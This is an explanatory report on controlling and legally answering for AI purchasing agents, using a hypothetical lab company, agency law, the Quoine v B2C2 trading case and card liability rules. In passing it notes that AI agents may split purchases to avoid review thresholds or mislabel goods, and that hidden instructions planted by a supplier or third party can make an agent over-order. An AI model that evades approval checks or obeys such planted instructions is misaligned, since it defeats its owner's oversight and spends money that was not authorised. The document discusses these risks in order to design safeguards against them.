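Existing software allows some variation. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains how companies can automatically approve expenses below an amount such as $1,000, or only those from certain departments, merchants or categories. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise favor a different degree of autonomy for each class of action.

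The main advantage of a fixed amount is that it is easy to understand and test. But agents and employees may split purchases to stay below any known threshold. Variable thresholds add another way to avoid review, since an agent could describe custom equipment as ordinary parts. The purchasing system should therefore classify orders using the approved supplier list and past purchases rather than the agent's description.

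A supplier's record is useful but can mislead, because a dishonest supplier could fill several small orders correctly to qualify for a higher threshold, then cheat on a large one. Aldwick should raise the threshold gradually and require a review whenever an order is much larger than the supplier's previous ones.

The agent's own record is even less reliable. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GLM 5.2 sent 2% of its purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers at one reasoning setting and 20% at a higher one. Results vary too much between runs to attribute the difference to the setting, but it is another reason to review an agent's limit when its setup changes. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers also made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. If Aldwick raised the threshold automatically after a few good months, it might reduce its checks while the agent's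 choices were getting worse.

Three or four classes of purchase, each with a fixed threshold, would give most of the benefit without making the rules hard to follow. Software could lower a threshold immediately after a bad delivery, but a person should look at the sampled orders and the delivered goods before raising it again.

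## Whether a company is bound when its agent exceeds a limit

Suppose Aldwick's laboratory agent, which may never commit more than $10,000, orders $24,000 of measuring stations without a review, and the supplier accepts. Aldwick may have to pay even though the order broke Aldwick's rules. Much depends on what the supplier knew or should have known, and suppliers rarely know their customers' internal limits.

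### When an employee exceeds a limit

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Aldwick is a principal, and its laboratory manager is one of its legal agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, describes two kinds of authority she might have.

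She has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what Aldwick has told her, that Aldwick wants her to place the order. She has apparent authority if the supplier reasonably believes that she may place it, and that belief is traceable to something Aldwick said or did, such as putting her in charge of the laboratory's purchases. Her $10,000 limit restricts her actual authority, but not her apparent authority if the supplier doesn't know about the limit.

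The Duke University law professor DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes two cases that show how far apparent authority extends. In the first, Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that compared live singing with its recordings. The man who hired them had been told to make their pay depend on each recital's revenue, but he promised to pay them regardless, as was normal in the music business. The singers didn't know about his instructions, and the court held the company to his promise.

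In the other case, a man bought scrap railcars from the railroad CSX, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. He had used an email address at a company called Recovery Express, so CSX sued that company. CSX lost because an email address shows some connection with a company but not the power to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, the court said, even a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

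The supplier also can't rely only on the manager's own word. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. If the manager tells a supplier that she has no limit, that alone doesn't bind Aldwick. Her signature on a purchase mandate doesn't either, unless Aldwick has given the supplier some reason to trust it.

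Splitting a purchase strengthens the supplier's position. If Aldwick's policy applies the manager's limit to the total purchase, she has no actual authority to buy three $8,000 stations in separate orders. But each order looks ordinary, so a supplier has less reason to doubt her authority than if she had placed one $24,000 order.

Aldwick may have a claim against the manager afterward, because an employee has a duty to stay within her actual authority, but it has no such claim against software.

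### Why software is not a legal agent

Only a person, including a company or another organization with legal rights and duties, can be an agent in this sense. DeMott explains that the law treats a computer program as its user's tool, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

American statutes use the term "electronic agent" but reach the same result. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also contract with a person. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* is one state's version. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. DeMott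 notes that a federal statute treats electronic agents the same way.

Aldwick therefore can't avoid being bound by an order just because no employee saw it. But section 14 doesn't settle who is responsible for the order or what happens if it was a mistake. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, goes further, but it is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it.

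Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide (2025) lists facts that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

Article 7 leaves the law of agency in place, so a court may need to decide first whose act an order was, and then whether that person had authority to bind the company. Suppose a junior employee uses her own AI assistant to order a $24,000 station in Aldwick's name. The order is probably her act, and the court would then ask whether she had actual or apparent authority to bind Aldwick. But if Aldwick deployed the AI agent to buy laboratory supplies, the order is probably Aldwick's own act.

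An internal limit may therefore protect a company less when it buys through software than when it buys through an employee. A supplier that dealt with an unauthorized employee must point to something the company did that made her seem authorized. When the company's own software exceeds the limit, the company bears the risk by default and needs a reason to escape the contract.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

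One possible reason is mistake, which the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) examines in a case about automated trading. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies and was also the main trader on it. The trouble developed in four steps:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders.
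2. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining offers to exchange bitcoin and ether, two digital currencies.
3. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few offers left that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
4. The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally based its offers on other traders' prices, but when there were too few of them it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04.

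The customers bought about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. They didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms called a completed order "irreversible".

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

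Nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were complete, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five chose the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept its offer, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. They also counted anything he or the people running the program learned before the trades, because otherwise a firm could discover a mistake and leave its program running to exploit it.

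Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written nearly all of its program. He chose the 10-bitcoin price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and thought a sale at that price was unlikely. He didn't know that Quoine's program had failed. The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had done what they were written to do. The trades stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

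Jonathan Mance, dissenting, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought the answer was obvious, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because nobody had argued that this would harm B2C2 or an innocent third party.

The majority called this approach artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't reserved a right to review the results. The trial judge had taken a similar view in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019), writing that traders must have their own procedures to guard against the risks of automated trading.

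The majority's rule lets traders rely on completed trades, but it favors a seller who never thought about buyers' mistakes over one who did. Mance's rule seems fairer in a case this extreme, though courts would have to decide how abnormal a price must be for it to apply.

Neither rule would help Aldwick with most mistakes. If its agent agreed to pay $85,000 for a $340 seal kit, 250 times the normal price, Mance's approach would probably let Aldwick cancel. But if the agent orders ten kits for $3,400 when the laboratory needs one, the supplier sees an ordinary order and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

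It also matters who planted a hidden instruction. If the supplier planted it to make agents order too much, the majority's test covers the case, because the supplier knew about the mistake and meant to profit from it. If someone else planted it, the majority's reasoning favors the supplier. The judges gave the example of a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because of a third person's lie. The contract stands if the seller didn't know about the lie.

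### When the software is a language model

The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The programmer's knowledge was therefore a reasonable guide to why each program acted as it did. A language model's developers don't fix its choices in advance, and they have probably never heard of Aldwick or its suppliers. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

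The rules for deciding whose act an order is hardly change for AI agents. The Model Law expressly covers systems that aren't deterministic, and DeMott's account of software as a tool already includes failures that nobody foresaw. It is harder to decide what a company knew when its software handled the deal. Suppose Aldwick's agent orders 1,000 seal kits from a supplier that uses an AI agent to handle sales. The sales agent writes in its reasoning that the buyer probably meant 10, then accepts the order. None of the supplier's employees knew about the mistake, but it was mentioned in the supplier's records. A court might decide that the supplier should have known, or it might consider only what the supplier's staff knew when they set up the agent. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this and left the question to judges.

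The Model Law does have an optional rule on unexpected actions. Under article 8, the other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

The rule covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from a system that is working as designed. It could therefore apply to a hidden instruction from a third party, but only if the supplier should have realized that something was wrong.

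Aldwick might also struggle with the first condition. The better known it becomes that AI agents make mistakes, the harder it is for a company to argue that it couldn't have expected one. A tested hard cap of $10,000 would be good evidence that Aldwick didn't expect a $24,000 order, but it wouldn't show that the supplier knew this.

In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of terms that companies could put in their contracts. Neither project is legislation, and the institute had not approved the May 28, 2026 draft of the business terms.

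### Who bears the loss on a card

If Aldwick has already paid by card, its agreement with the card provider affects whether it can get the money back, even if it owes the supplier nothing. Mercury tells customers that they are responsible for how an agent uses its card, just as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. Customers can still dispute charges in the usual way, and Mercury also has a fraud process for card details stolen by "a genuine outside party (not your own agent)".

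| What happens | How Mercury's explanation seems to apply |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a request and buys ten kits | The customer is responsible |
| The supplier takes the money and never ships | The customer can dispute the charge |
| A thief copies the card number and uses it | The fraud process applies |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent buy ten kits | Unclear, because an outsider caused the purchase but the customer's agent made it |

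This explanation is only a summary, and the card agreements govern. Recovering a payment doesn't necessarily cancel the order, so the supplier may still claim the price.

### Making a limit count against the seller

A supplier that knows about a limit can't reasonably believe that an order above it is authorized. Aldwick should therefore tell its regular suppliers about the limits that matter most, preferably in a signed supply agreement. The agreement could require the manager to confirm any order above $500 from the agent's account. Where the Model Law is in force, article 7 would also give effect to a procedure that the parties have agreed on for deciding which orders count as Aldwick's.

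Publishing the limit on a website may not be enough. A month before the disputed trades, Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The trial judge held that the warning wasn't part of Quoine's contract with B2C2. Quoine appealed on this point and lost.

Aldwick also has to act consistently with the limit. If it pays three invoices above the limit without comment, the supplier has good reason to believe a fourth order above the limit is authorized. Aldwick may reasonably pay for goods it can use, but it should tell the supplier in writing that the order exceeded the agent's authority. It should also tell suppliers when it withdraws an agent's authority, because apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends.

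Telling a supplier the limit on each order doesn't prevent a purchase from being split into smaller orders. If the supplier knows only about the $500 limit, it can accept six orders of $480 each in good faith. Aldwick should also give the supplier a limit on total spending, such as $3,000 in 30 days. Even then, three suppliers could each sell the agent $2,000 of parts in a month without learning that it had exceeded the total. But a salesperson who suggests splitting a purchase to avoid approval can hardly claim to have believed that the purchase was authorized.

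A signed mandate can give the supplier notice of the agent's limits on a single purchase. If the mandate allows one seal kit and the supplier accepts an order for ten, the supplier will struggle to argue that the order looked authorized. But the Agent Payments Protocol normally hides the maximum price from the supplier, so the mandate gives no notice of that limit.

A failed payment may not prevent a contract. An online shop usually learns that a card has failed before it ships anything, and its terms may provide that no contract exists until the customer pays. But if the agent accepts a $9,900 quote for a custom station by email and the card's $500 limit then blocks the deposit, the supplier may already have a contract, and Aldwick may simply be late in paying. In Quoine's case, the trades remained valid although the buyers didn't have enough bitcoin to pay for them. That case didn't involve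 a declined card, but it suggests that a buyer's inability to pay doesn't by itself undo a contract. When a card or wallet blocks a payment, Aldwick should check whether the agent has already placed an order and, if so, ask the supplier to cancel it before work begins.
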